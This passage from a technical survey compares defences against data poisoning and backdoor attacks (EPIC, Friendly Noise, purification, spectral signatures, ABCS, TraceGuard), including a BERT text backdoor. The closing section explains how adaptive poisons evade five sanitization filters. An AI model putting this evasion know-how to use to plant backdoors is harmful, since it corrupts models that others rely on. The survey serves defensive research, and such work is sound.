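| No defence | 25% | 92.48% | 15 min | 45% | 94.95% | 78 min |
| 10% | 2.7% | 90.92% | 22 min | 2.3% | 92.50% | 110 min |
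| 20% | 1.3% | 88.95% | 19 min | 1.0% | 89.71% | 95 min |
| 30% | 1.0% | 87.03% | 17 min | 0.7% | 87.05% | 88 min |

Yang and colleagues don't say which medoid share produced their main result of 1% success and 90.26% accuracy, which matches none of these rows.

The smallest share provides most of the protection. In the 200-epoch runs, going from 10% to 30% protects one or two more datasets out of 100 and lowers accuracy by 5.45 points. A larger share is easier to justify against a stronger attack. When Yang and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255 and trained for 40 epochs on 20 new datasets, Gradient Matching succeeded on 18 without a defence, on two with a 10% share and on none with a 20% share. Accuracy was 91.15% at 10% and 89.07% at 20%.

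EPIC also lowers accuracy more when training runs longer. An undefended network gains 2.5 points from the extra 160 epochs, whereas a network with a 30% medoid share gains almost nothing. The longer run has 17 selection rounds instead of five, and EPIC probably cancels the benefit of more training by continuing to drop clean pictures.

EPIC adds between 13% and 47% to the training time. Training is faster with the larger shares because their longer warm-up leaves fewer selection rounds and the network has fewer pictures left to train on afterwards. This is a small increase for a defence, but Yang and colleagues' description of it as "nearly no extra time" understates the increase for the 10% share.

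### What other tests found

Four later papers ran EPIC or reported results for it. Liu and colleagues, the same three researchers as Yang and colleagues, compared it with their second defence, Friendly Noise. The other three papers come from separate groups: De Gaspari and colleagues; Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023), in *Mendata*; and Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*. All four papers propose a competing defence, so the researchers had little reason to look for the best settings for EPIC.

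| Test | Attack and training | EPIC's medoid share, warm-up and interval | Attack success without → with EPIC | Accuracy without → with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Gradient Matching, from scratch, 20 datasets | 10%, 5 epochs, 1 epoch | 75% → 0% | 93.50% → 90.04% |
| Huang and colleagues | Gradient Matching, from scratch, 20 datasets | 20%, 1 epoch, 5 epochs | 85% → 25% | 91.97% → 88.42% |
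| Branch and colleagues | Gradient Matching, from scratch | not given | 44% → 10% | 94.84% → 85.14% |
| Liu and colleagues | Sleeper Agent, from scratch, 24 datasets | 20%, 5 epochs, 2 epochs | 83.48% → 9.10% | 91.56% → 86.21% |
| Huang and colleagues | Sleeper Agent, from scratch, 20 datasets | 20%, 1 epoch, 5 epochs | 89.47% → 16.12% | 91.93% → 88.43% |
| Branch and colleagues | Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor | not given | 43.95% → 27.31% | 94.89% → 82.20% |
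| Branch and colleagues | Bullseye Polytope, all layers of a pretrained network | not given | 46% → 42% | 89.84% → 81.95% |
| De Gaspari and colleagues | Bullseye Polytope, last layer only, 30 targets | 10%, rest not given | 100% → 0% | 89.45% → 73.90% |

The Sleeper Agent results are fairly close to the original 11.55%. Liu and colleagues measured 23.93% with a 10% medoid share, so the backdoor is one case where a larger share clearly helps.

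The Gradient Matching results agree less well. In Yang and colleagues' test, none of the 20 attacks succeeded. Huang and colleagues used the same perturbation budget, number of epochs and medoid share, but five of their 20 attacks succeeded. If the true success rate were the same in both tests, all five successes would fall in Huang and colleagues' test only about 2% of the time. They mention the earlier result in a footnote but don't explain the difference.

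The settings could plausibly explain the different results. Huang and colleagues started dropping pictures after one epoch and then did so every five epochs, a schedule they say EPIC's developers suggested. For a 20% share, the published settings are a warm-up of 20 epochs and a selection every two. After only one epoch of warm-up, the first round would drop mostly clean pictures, and the longer interval gives poisons more time to act between rounds. Liu and colleagues, if they follow the original notation, used a warm-up of five epochs and a selection after every epoch, and EPIC stopped all 20 attacks in their test. Nobody seems to have tested the two schedules side by side.

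The figures from Branch and colleagues are harder to interpret. They don't say what settings they used for EPIC, how many datasets they used or whether they ran EPIC themselves, and the paper they cite for it is about an unrelated system with the same acronym. Their accuracy of 85.14% for Gradient Matching is lower than Yang and colleagues measured at any medoid share, so the settings were probably different. The 42% attack success and 81.95% accuracy are both for Bullseye Polytope with all layers trained, where Yang and colleagues had reported 0% success and no loss of accuracy. The undefended attack succeeded 80% of the time in one paper and 46% in the other, so the victim models must have been trained differently too. For Narcissus, the standard deviation of the success rate was 34 points, so EPIC probably worked on some models and hardly at all on others.

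De Gaspari and colleagues explain why their accuracy is so much lower. Yang and colleagues had used the same 50,000 pictures to pretrain the network and to train its last layer, so the features already fitted every clean picture that EPIC might drop. De Gaspari and colleagues call this reuse atypical and trained the last layer on 500 new pictures, 50 from each class. They also allowed a poison budget of 14% and counted only attacks that had succeeded without a defence.

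In that setting EPIC stopped every attack by all three methods tested, but accuracy fell to between 70% and 74% with a 10% medoid share. With a 30% share and the optimiser from the original paper, it fell to about 16%, little better than guessing among ten classes. A 30% share means 15 medoids in a class of 50, so a few rounds can remove much of the class. The network had already learned these ten classes and should need only a handful of pictures of each to train a last layer, so EPIC may have emptied some classes almost completely.

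Developers often use transfer learning because they have few pictures of their own. The original result of 1% attack success with no loss of accuracy therefore doesn't apply to one of the most common uses of transfer learning. In a second test, with a network pretrained on a different dataset, accuracy again fell, from 87.83% to about 70–72%.

### Training against simulated poisons

A defence that keeps every picture avoids this problem. Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training, in which a network practises on attacks during training. For every mini-batch, the training program does the following:

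1. It splits the pictures at random into pretend poisons and pretend targets.
2. It chooses the most common label among the pretend poisons as the attacker's label.
3. It runs a short poisoning attack, altering the pretend poisons so that training on them would make the network give the targets that label.
4. It trains the network on both groups with their original labels.

This teaches the network to classify the targets correctly even when altered pictures push it towards misclassifying them. The attack in step 3 is Gradient Matching with five optimisation steps instead of 250. It still works well because the program attacks the current network, while a real attacker has to prepare poisons on a different network.

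When three-quarters of each batch were pretend poisons, this *adversarial poisoning* lowered the success rate of Gradient Matching from 90% to 0% in 20 trials. The defender doesn't need to guess the real attack. A network trained against Gradient Matching also resisted Bullseye Polytope in all 20 transfer-learning trials, while two attacks succeeded against a network trained against Bullseye Polytope itself. Smaller shares of pretend poisons gave little protection in transfer learning, where 70% to 90% of attacks then succeeded.

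Simulating a visible patch is more difficult. Geiping and colleagues spent six hours per run optimising a worst-case patch, but this did not reduce the success rate of a backdoor that used a small logo. Pasting in random pieces of other pictures took no extra time and lowered the success rate from 79.68% to 25.62%.

How EPIC compares with adversarial poisoning depends on how long the network trains. In Yang and colleagues' 40-epoch runs on the 100 Gradient Matching datasets, adversarial poisoning with half of each batch as pretend poisons let 1% of attacks succeed at 90.67% accuracy. EPIC needed a 20% medoid share to come close to that success rate, and its accuracy was then 88.95%. However, adversarial poisoning took 122 minutes, while EPIC took 19. In the 80-epoch test by Liu and colleagues, the strongest version of adversarial poisoning reached 91.29% accuracy with no successful attacks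 in 20 trials, while EPIC reached 90.04% accuracy. Adversarial poisoning took four and a half hours and EPIC took 48 minutes. EPIC's main advantage is its speed, but on TinyImageNet it was also more accurate, with 57.50% against 53.54%, and took one hour instead of seven.

### Adding noise that the network can tolerate

Friendly Noise exploits the sensitivity of poisons to small changes. Liu and colleagues train the network for five epochs and then compute, for each picture $x_i$, the largest alteration that hardly changes the network's output:

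$$n_i=\arg\min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\zeta}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x_i+n)\,\|\,f(x_i)\big)-\lambda\|n\|_2$$

The first term measures how much the predicted probabilities change, the second rewards larger noise, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. No pixel value may change by more than $\zeta = 16/255$. For the rest of training, the program adds this noise to the picture, together with fresh random noise in every epoch.

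In the 80-epoch test, Friendly Noise stopped all 20 Gradient Matching attacks and reached 91.52% accuracy in 37 minutes, making it faster and more accurate than EPIC. The two methods were closer on the 24 Sleeper Agent datasets. Friendly Noise left the backdoor working on 21.52% of patched pictures with 89.76% accuracy, about the same as EPIC with a 10% medoid share. With a 20% share, EPIC left the backdoor working less often but lost more accuracy. Huang and colleagues later found that Friendly Noise protected better than EPIC at similar accuracy. Under Friendly Noise, none of their 20 Gradient Matching attacks succeeded, and the backdoor's success rate was 12.87%.

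The optimised part of the noise may contribute little. When Liu and colleagues tested random noise alone, uniform noise also stopped every attack, and accuracy was 91.61%. Other kinds of random noise reduced accuracy more, so combining optimised and random noise may be safer when the defender can't tune the noise.

Friendly Noise does poorly in transfer learning. The Bullseye Polytope attack still succeeded 35% of the time, down from 100%, and accuracy fell from 92.13% to 79.35%. This is likely because the frozen layers were not trained on such noise and can't adapt to it. EPIC worked with almost no problems in a similar setting with the usual 8/255 perturbation budget, so neither defence is better in every setting.

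### Redrawing the pictures

Purification alters the training pictures to erase any poison before the classifier learns from them. Mendata starts with a reference set of mostly clean pictures and alters the others until their features are distributed similarly to the reference set's. It measures similarity by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The method alternates between training a small network to tell the two sets apart and adjusting the pictures that look least like the reference set.

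With a perfectly clean reference set of about 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, Mendata stopped all 20 Gradient Matching attacks at 91.44% accuracy, and the backdoor worked on 2.76% of patched pictures. This isn't an equal comparison with EPIC, which doesn't need any pictures known to be clean. Huang and colleagues also tried reference sets chosen by an existing poison detector. With 3,000 pictures from each class, Mendata again stopped all 20 targeted attacks, at 89.49% accuracy, but plain random noise also stopped all 20, at 89.11%. Mendata did better against the backdoor, which worked on 4.99% of patched pictures, compared with 30.56% for random noise.

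*Generative* purification replaces each picture with a version produced by a model of what natural pictures look like. PureGen, an earlier method by some of the PureVQ-GAN researchers, changes the suspect picture in hundreds of small steps to make it more likely under the model. PureVQ-GAN takes one step. An encoder turns the picture into an 8 × 8 grid of vectors and swaps each one for the nearest of 512 standard vectors, and a decoder redraws the picture from the result. To keep its output sharp, the decoder is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish real pictures from redrawn ones. The grid takes up 72 bytes (64 choices of 9 bits each), compared with 3,072 bytes for the original picture, which leaves little room for the attacker's fine alterations.

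The newest side-by-side results are those of Branch and colleagues. Each cell gives attack success, then accuracy:

| Defence | Gradient Matching | Narcissus backdoor | Bullseye Polytope, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44%, 94.84% | 43.95%, 94.89% | 46%, 89.84% |
| Friendly Noise | 0%, 91.15% | 8.32%, 91.01% | 8%, 87.82% |
| JPEG compression | 0%, 90.00% | 1.78%, 92.94% | 0%, 90.40% |
| PureGen, diffusion model | 0%, 90.93% | 1.64%, 90.99% | 0%, 91.53% |
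| PureGen, energy-based model | 1%, 92.98% | 1.39%, 92.92% | 0%, 87.52% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0%, 92.80% | 1.64%, 94.61% | 0%, 91.43% |

Every method in the table provides better protection and higher accuracy than the same paper reports for EPIC. The paper doesn't describe how EPIC was set up, so the ranking among the other methods is more informative than their lead over EPIC. Saving the pictures as JPEG files protects almost as well as the generative models, with accuracy at most about three points lower than PureVQ-GAN's, but the attackers in this comparison had apparently not prepared for compression.

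PureVQ-GAN learns from the poisoned dataset itself, so it needs no clean pictures either. Branch and colleagues say it purifies more than 50 times faster than iterative methods like PureGen, but they don't report how long the purifier takes to train. The purifier has 300 million parameters, compared with 11 million for the classifier.

Their reported peak signal-to-noise ratio, above 40 decibels, is hard to reconcile with their explanation. It corresponds to a typical difference of less than 2.6 levels per pixel value between the redrawn pictures and the originals, and it would be surprising if 72 bytes could reproduce a picture that precisely. If they compared the redrawn pictures with the poisoned versions, much of an 8-level alteration should also have survived, and something other than the loss of fine detail would have to explain why the attacks failed.

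## What other signs separate harmful from harmless training examples?

EPIC drops pictures whose gradients don't resemble those of other pictures in their class. Other filters use different signs, each based on an assumption about what poisons are like. Researchers designed most of these filters against backdoor attacks, in which hundreds or thousands of poisons often carry the same trigger. Poisons made for targeted attacks, such as Gradient Matching, may not show the same signs.

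### Unusual features

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assume that a trained network computes different features for poisons than for clean pictures with the same label. Their attacker puts a small mark on pictures of airplanes, for example, and labels them "bird". The defender trains a network on all the data and then takes these steps for each class:

1. Compute the features $R(x_i)$ of every picture and their average $\bar R$.
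2. Find the direction $v$ along which the features vary most.
3. Give each picture the score $\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
4. Remove the highest-scoring pictures, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons expected.

The defender then trains a new network on the remaining pictures.

The method works if the poisons themselves cause the variation along $v$. Suppose that the features of clean pictures have a variance of $\sigma^2$ in every direction, that the poisons' features vary by the same amount around their own average, and that the two averages are a distance $\Delta$ apart. If poisons make up a share $q$ of the class, the variance along the line between the averages is

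$$\sigma^2+q(1-q)\Delta^2$$

With $q$ = 5% and $\Delta = 10\sigma$, this is 5.75 times the variance in any other direction, so $v$ points from the clean pictures to the poisons. With $q$ = 1%, it is only about twice the variance in any other direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if $\Delta^2$ is at least $6\sigma^2/q$, which is a distance of $11\sigma$ for 5% and $24\sigma$ for 1%. Smaller distances may also be enough, but a small group of poisons has to lie further from the clean pictures than a large one.

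In experiments, 250 poisons made a network misclassify more than 90% of marked test pictures. After filtering and retraining, the misclassification rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method failed on raw pixels because the mark was too faint to stand out. Training amplifies the mark because it is the only feature that predicts the poisons' label.

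An attacker who doesn't mislabel pictures or show the trigger can avoid leaving this sign. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test on 800 pictures of one class, 100 of them poisons. The filter removed 135, but for most pairs of classes none was a poison. Removing 135 at random would have caught about 17 poisons, so these poisons looked more typical of the class than many clean pictures did. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies this filtering method for models of program code.

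Activation clustering makes a similar assumption. As Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) describe it in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, it divides the features into two groups and discards the smaller one. One group is normally smaller even when there are no poisons, so this version also discards pictures from clean data.

*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* drops a picture if another label is more common among its nearest neighbours in feature space. This works against Feature Collision, because a poisoned frog with an airplane's features has airplanes for neighbours. It works less well against mislabelled backdoors, because if hundreds of marked pictures have similar features and the same wrong label, each one's neighbours are other poisons with that label.

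### High loss

Trimmed-loss training alternates between training the network and leaving out the examples with the highest loss, on the assumption that bad examples are hard to fit. This makes sense for random labelling errors, which have no common pattern to learn. But backdoor poisons share a trigger that the network can learn, so their loss soon falls, and the examples with the highest loss are then difficult clean pictures.

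Jin and colleagues avoid having to decide in advance whether poisons have a high or a low loss. They assume instead that training on poisons doesn't help a network classify clean pictures, and that training on clean pictures doesn't help it classify poisons. To make this precise, they measure how well a network learns a set $S$ from a random part of the combined data:

$$\operatorname{err}(S\mid T)=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim S\cup T}\big[\text{error on } S \text{ after training on } S'\big]$$

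$S'$ contains a fixed share of each class, typically a quarter or a half. The set $T$ is *incompatible* with $S$ if the error with $T$ added, $\operatorname{err}(S\mid T)$, is at least as high as the error without it.

They prove that one simple backdoor has this property. In an example with frogs and airplanes, clean frogs have features near (10, 0) and clean airplanes near (−10, 0). The attacker changes some frogs to (10, 10) and labels them "airplane", and changes some airplanes to (−10, −10) and labels them "frog". A classifier trained only on clean pictures uses just the first feature and misclassifies every poison, while one trained only on poisons misclassifies every clean picture. But a classifier trained on both can use the score $z_1-2z_2$, which classifies the clean pictures correctly and gives the poisons the attacker's labels.

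If clean and poisoned data are fully incompatible, the smallest subset with the lowest possible error of this kind contains only clean pictures or only poisons. Finding it exactly would mean training on every possible subset, so Jin and colleagues use an approximation:

1. Train a network on a random part of the current subset.
2. Compute the loss for every picture and keep the share with the lowest losses as the new subset.
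3. Repeat with a smaller and smaller share, then set the final subset aside.
4. Start again with the remaining pictures until every picture belongs to a subset.
5. Train one network on each subset and test it on all the subsets. If it classifies more than half of a subset correctly, it votes to keep that subset, and its vote counts in proportion to the number of pictures it trained on.
6. Discard every subset that doesn't receive more than half of the total vote.

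If a network learns the trigger first, the poisons may gather in one of the early low-loss subsets. Trimmed-loss training would keep them, but here the networks trained on clean subsets vote them out. The vote works only if most of the pictures are clean.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on 165 combinations of attack, classes and poison budget, using CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset. In 134 of them, the trigger changed a correct classification to the attacker's label less than 1% of the time. Accuracy fell from about 93% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 94% on the traffic signs. In 24 tests with small patches and wrong labels, the method succeeded 22 times, while the best of three earlier filters (spectral signatures, activation clustering and trimmed-loss training) succeeded five times.

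Its weakest results were for larger images pasted into CIFAR-10 pictures. The defence succeeded in six of eight tests when poisons made up 5% of the class the attacker took them from, but in one of eight when they made up 20%.

Jin and colleagues tested the method only on backdoors. It succeeded in 41 of 45 tests against a clean-label backdoor, but that attack strongly distorts the pictures before adding the trigger. Gradient Matching poisons have correct labels and only small alterations, so a network trained on clean pictures would probably classify most of them correctly and vote to keep them.

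### Learning the poisons first

Anti-backdoor learning assumes that a network learns poisons unusually fast, the opposite of what trimmed-loss training assumes. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) describes its three stages. The defender trains on all the data for 20 epochs and isolates the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, then trains further on the rest. Finally, the defender raises the loss on the isolated pictures, which should make the network forget the trigger they share.

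The defender only needs to find enough examples of the trigger, not every poison. But if the isolated pictures are clean, the network forgets something useful. When Zhao and Wressnegger ran the method on clean CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83.42%, compared with 94.64% for ordinary training. Against WaNet, a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the picture, the average success rate was 60%, with a standard deviation of 49 points over five runs, so the defence worked almost completely in some runs and failed almost completely in others.

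Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection (ABCS) also exploits fast learning, but it looks for useful clean pictures instead of poisons. It keeps a little over half of CIFAR-10 and discards many clean pictures with the rest. This is safer than trying to keep every clean picture, because the defender can discard all the doubtful ones.

ABCS measures how uncertain the network is about a picture by the entropy of its predicted probabilities:

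$$H(x)=-\sum_{c=1}^{C}p(c\mid x)\ln p(c\mid x)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, entropy is 2.30 if the network considers all of them equally likely, 0.67 if it gives one class 60% and another 40%, and 0.08 if it gives one class 99% and spreads the rest evenly.

The network's predictions on backdoor poisons soon have low entropy because the trigger is easy to learn. In the main tests, usually 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures carried the trigger and the attacker's label. These pictures repeatedly push the network's parameters in similar directions, so the network quickly becomes almost certain of the label whenever it detects the trigger. Clean pictures of frogs vary in shape, colour and background, so the network takes longer to learn what they have in common.

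### Adding up entropy

At any one epoch, a poison can have a higher entropy than some clean pictures. ABCS therefore averages entropy over $T$ epochs:

$$\text{CENT}(x_i)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{H_t(x_i)-H_t^{\min}}{H_t^{\max}-H_t^{\min}}$$

$H_t^{\min}$ and $H_t^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any picture in epoch $t$. Rescaling each epoch's entropies to run from 0 to 1 stops the early epochs, when all entropies are high, from dominating the average.

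Suppose there are four pictures and three epochs, and the defender wants to keep two pictures. The table gives each picture's entropy, with the rescaled value in brackets:

| Picture | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | CENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult clean | 2.00 (1.00) | 1.50 (1.00) | 0.50 (1.00) | 1.00 |
| Ordinary clean | 1.60 (0.75) | 0.94 (0.60) | 0.14 (0.10) | 0.48 |
| Easy clean | 1.20 (0.50) | 0.38 (0.20) | 0.10 (0.00) | 0.23 |
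| Poison | 0.40 (0.00) | 0.10 (0.00) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.17 |

If the defender used only epoch 3, the poison would have the second-highest entropy and enter the coreset. Over all three epochs, the poison has the lowest score, so the defender keeps the difficult and ordinary clean pictures.

### Learn, unlearn and accumulate

ABCS begins with a warm-up of ten epochs on all the data, which gives the network time to learn the trigger. The warm-up also determines the size of the coreset, which is the number of pictures whose cumulative entropy is above a threshold. The threshold is the average rescaled entropy of the pictures that the network classifies correctly. Including misclassified pictures in the average would raise the threshold and make the coreset smaller. On TinyImageNet, including them reduced the coreset from 82% to 49% of the data and accuracy from 61% to 39%.

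The selection phase lasts 40 epochs. Each one has three steps:

1. **Learn.** Train the network on all the data for one epoch.
2. **Unlearn.** Take the pictures with above-average entropy and make the network less certain about them.
3. **Accumulate.** Compute every picture's entropy, rescale it and add it to the picture's running total.

In the unlearning step, ABCS replaces each label with a much weaker target. With ten classes, the target is 19% for the correct class and 9% for each of the others, which gives an entropy of 2.27, close to the maximum of 2.30. A penalty on changes to the network's parameters and a lower learning rate prevent the step from destroying what the network has learned. Poisons that the network already classifies with high confidence are not in the unlearning set, so their entropy should stay low while the entropy of clean pictures classified with low confidence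 rises.

After the last epoch, ABCS keeps the pictures with the highest totals and trains a new network on them from scratch. The defender discards the old network, which contains the backdoor.

Unlearning matters most for triggers that a network learns slowly. Selecting examples by cumulative entropy alone worked well against Blend, an attack that overlays a faint second picture, but some WaNet poisons still entered the coreset. The warm-up reduced their number, and the unlearning step reduced it further.

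### Results on eight backdoors

Zhao and Wressnegger tested ABCS and five earlier defences against eight backdoors, with five runs each. The poison budget was 5% of the data for seven attacks and half of the target class for the clean-label one. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on CIFAR-10, and accuracy averaged 94.41%. With the defences, the CIFAR-10 results were:

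| Defence | How it works | Average attack success | Highest attack success | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-backdoor learning | unlearns the pictures with the lowest loss | 25.58% | 62.35% | 88.63% |
| DBD | learns features without labels before splitting the data | 28.66% | 99.82% | 92.45% |
| CBD | trains a second network to be independent of a backdoored one | 43.94% | 83.08% | 90.40% |
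| V&B | uses a backdoored network to flag poisons | 21.48% | 96.03% | 93.92% |
| Harvey | learns the backdoor on purpose to find poisons | 15.32% | 75.42% | 93.66% |
| ABCS | keeps the pictures with the highest cumulative entropy | 1.84% | 5.71% | 94.38% |

Each highest success rate is the average over five runs of the attack that the defence handled worst. Every earlier defence failed against at least one attack, so a defender who didn't know which backdoor to expect could not have relied on any of them. On the traffic-sign dataset, the highest attack success rate with ABCS was 7.94%.

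Adaptive Blend, an attack designed to make poisons harder to separate from clean data, was the hardest for ABCS on both datasets. Under this attack, the CIFAR-10 coreset contained 0.54% poisons, or about 150 of the original 2,500. For four of the other seven attacks, the coresets contained no poisons. When the poison budget fell to 1%, the network learned the trigger more slowly and a few more poisons entered the coreset, but attack success stayed below 5%.

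ABCS used about 55% of CIFAR-10 and lost almost no accuracy, whereas EPIC lost two to eight points in the 200-epoch runs. Much of this difference is probably due to which clean pictures each method drops. ABCS drops pictures that the network learns easily, which tend to resemble many others. EPIC drops pictures with no close neighbours, so the remaining data may lack the information they contained. On clean data, ABCS again matched ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and lost about one point on TinyImageNet.

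Training on the smaller coreset also helps offset the time spent on selection. The whole procedure took 0.97 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 times as long on TinyImageNet.

The same method works to some extent for text. Zhao and Wressnegger fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With ABCS, a backdoor triggered by a rare word succeeded 4.9% of the time, and one triggered by a particular sentence structure 12.7%.

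### Why other coresets contain poisons

Selecting data by its entropy at only one epoch makes the result depend on chance. Zhao and Wressnegger selected 40% of the data after different epochs of training on Blend poisons. Some coresets were almost clean, but more often they contained many poisons. The problem grew worse near the end of training, when the entropy of most clean pictures had also fallen, nearly closing the gap with the poisons.

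However, accumulating a score over epochs doesn't always make it work. The EL2N score uses the length of $p_i-y_i$, the same output gradient that EPIC compares between pictures. When accumulated, it reduced Blend's success to between 2% and 6% but failed against WaNet. Least confidence, which considers only the probability of the most likely class, still selected many Blend poisons after accumulation.

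Coverage-based selection methods such as k-Center Greedy choose pictures so that every picture in the dataset has a selected one nearby in feature space. If poisons occupy their own region of that space, the coreset has to include some of them. The isolated poison in the example with ten gradients became a medoid for the same reason. EPIC drops such medoids, whereas an ordinary coreset method trains on them.

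### Easy examples or isolated ones?

ABCS drops pictures that are easy for the network, while EPIC drops isolated ones, which are often difficult. The methods differ because their designers had different poisons in mind. ABCS assumes a large group of poisons with a common trigger that the network learns quickly. EPIC assumes that the effective poisons have no common pattern and move away from their own class one by one.

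EPIC would probably keep most of the poisons that ABCS is designed to remove. With 2,500 mislabelled pictures, poisons make up about a third of the pictures with the attacker's label. Once the network predicts that label for them with high confidence, their output gradients are all close to zero and therefore close to each other. The poisons then group together, and EPIC drops only medoids that are alone in their group.

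ABCS would probably keep many of the effective poisons in a Gradient Matching attack. These poisons have unusual predicted probabilities, and those near a class boundary have high entropy, which ABCS selects for. It could still remove some, because an isolated poison can have low entropy. For example, if the network confidently gives a poisoned frog the target's class, that poison has low entropy even though its gradient is unusual for a frog.

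Zhao and Wressnegger tested only backdoors and did not compare ABCS with EPIC, so these predictions are based on how the methods work. The closest evidence for the part about EPIC is its weak result against Narcissus, which puts the same trigger pattern on all its poisons. However, EPIC's settings in that test are unknown and could also explain the result.

Sleeper Agent falls between the two cases, because its poisons don't contain the trigger and the network has no visible shortcut to learn early. It was not among the eight attacks in the ABCS tests.

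### Patterns across images and text

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present *TraceGuard*, a method that looks for signs of poisoning in a collection of image-text pairs before training. They argue that a few poisons can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, which often requires repeating a phrase or a link between one kind of image and one kind of text. An attacker can make each pair look plausible, but hiding the common pattern might weaken the attack.

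A pretrained model, CLIP, turns every image and text into a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar numbers. TraceGuard uses these to compute six measures for each pair:

- **Neighbour support**, which counts as two measures. One takes the ten most similar images and averages the similarity between their texts and this pair's text. The other starts from the most similar texts and compares their images.
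- **Neighbour disagreement.** This compares the examples reached by going from image neighbours to text neighbours with those reached in the reverse order.
- **Support gap.** Neighbours that are close in one medium may be much less similar in the other, and this measures the difference.
- **Phrase frequency.** The share of the collection that contains the pair's most common phrase.
- **Erasure gain.** The largest increase in neighbour support from deleting a single phrase.

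If an attacker adds the same phrase to the captions of unrelated photographs, the captions become more similar without the photographs becoming more similar. Deleting the phrase makes each caption a better fit for photographs similar to its own.

TraceGuard combines the measures into five rankings and counts how many of them place each example in their top 10%. It then chooses one ranking and treats the top share $p$ of the data in that ranking as suspicious. Let $c$ be the average count inside that share minus the average count outside it. TraceGuard chooses the $p$ with the highest $p(c-2)$, provided that $c$ is at least 1.

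For example, suppose the top 5% of examples appear in four of the five lists on average. Since the average over all the data is 0.5, the rest appear in 0.32 lists on average, so $c$ is 3.68 and the value is 0.084. If the top 10% appear in three lists on average, $c$ is 2.78 and the value is 0.078, so TraceGuard would choose 5%.

It then tries to improve this first set. If many of the suspicious examples contain an otherwise rare phrase, it forms an alternative set of all the examples with that phrase, including any it had ranked too low. It can also cut the set down where a measure drops sharply. It removes the set with the greatest contrast in counts.

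### Removing the right examples

Across the 19 attack configurations that Li and colleagues tested, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of poisons and 5.4% of clean examples. Of the other filters, the one that removed the most poisons caught 46.9% of them and discarded 23.0% of clean examples. A filter based on the density of an example's neighbours in feature space caught only 7.4% of poisons. Models trained on the data filtered by TraceGuard had attack success rates of at most 1% in 13 configurations and at most 10% in 17.

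For three attacks, they compared TraceGuard with removing the same number of examples in other ways. The figures are average attack success rates over three training runs:

| Examples removed | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.37% | 67.19% | 88.67% |
| Random examples | 28.36% | 57.51% | 88.80% |
| Examples with unusual similarity or density | 26.76% | 61.95% | 87.87% |
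| TraceGuard's choice | 1.61% | 0.06% | 4.20% |
| All poisons and nothing else | 1.27% | 0.06% | 5.60% |

Removing random examples hardly helped, so the benefit did not come from training on less data. TraceGuard did about as well as a defender who knew which examples were poisons.

Removing most of the poisons does not always stop an attack. TraceGuard detected 91% of the poisons in ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack succeeded 94% of the time after filtering, compared with 93% before. In a separate control, removing only the detected poisons left a success rate of 79%, while removing all poisons reduced it to 1.55%. The missed poisons may have been unusually effective, or any tenth of the poisons may have been enough. Removing a random 91% of the poisons would help distinguish these explanations.

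Filtering also reduced ordinary performance by 14 and 19 percentage points in two of the attacks. Removing only the detected poisons reduced it by about as much, so the loss of clean examples was not the main reason. The models had apparently learned something useful for the ordinary task from the poisons.

TraceGuard's results depend strongly on the data and on the pretrained model. In the main BadCLIP++ test, it found all the poisons, which made up about 0.3% of the data, judging by the removal figures. In another test, with newly drawn samples, it found none at any of the four poison budgets between 0% and 5%. With a different version of CLIP, it found only 1% of the BadCLIP++ poisons in the original data.

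The procedure also cannot identify a collection as clean. Its rankings always have a top 10%, and if no share of the data meets the conditions, TraceGuard uses the smallest share it considers. On collections without poisons, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from a mixture of four. In the mixture, the share removed ranged from 6% of one source to 41% of another.

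## Do these defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Every filter in the previous section relies on some sign that poisons usually show, such as unusual features or low entropy. Geiping and colleagues note that an attacker can take any measure of abnormality a filter uses and make poisons that score as normal. An attack that uses knowledge of the defence is an *adaptive attack*.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed how much an attacker can gain from knowing the defence. They attacked linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, and tried to raise the error rate on all test data. The attacker could add poisons equal to 3% of the clean training set, and the defender then discarded the most abnormal 5% of each class before training. On the Enron e-mails, adding about 124 poisons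 to 4,137 training messages raised the spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, adding 750 poisons to 25,000 training reviews raised test error from 12% to 29%. None of the older attacks they tested got past the filters.

### How the poisons got past five filters

Koh and colleagues tested each attack separately against five filters and counted it as successful only if it substantially raised the error rate against all five.

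| Filter | Examples it discards | Why the poisons passed |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | far from the average of their class | the attacker kept them just inside the limit |
| Slab | far from that average along the line joining the two class averages | the attacker kept them just inside the limit |
| Loss | high loss in a model trained on all the data | the model fitted a tight group of poisons |
| SVD | far from the main directions of variation in the data | a tight group can influence those directions |
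| k-NN | far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | the other poisons were their neighbours |

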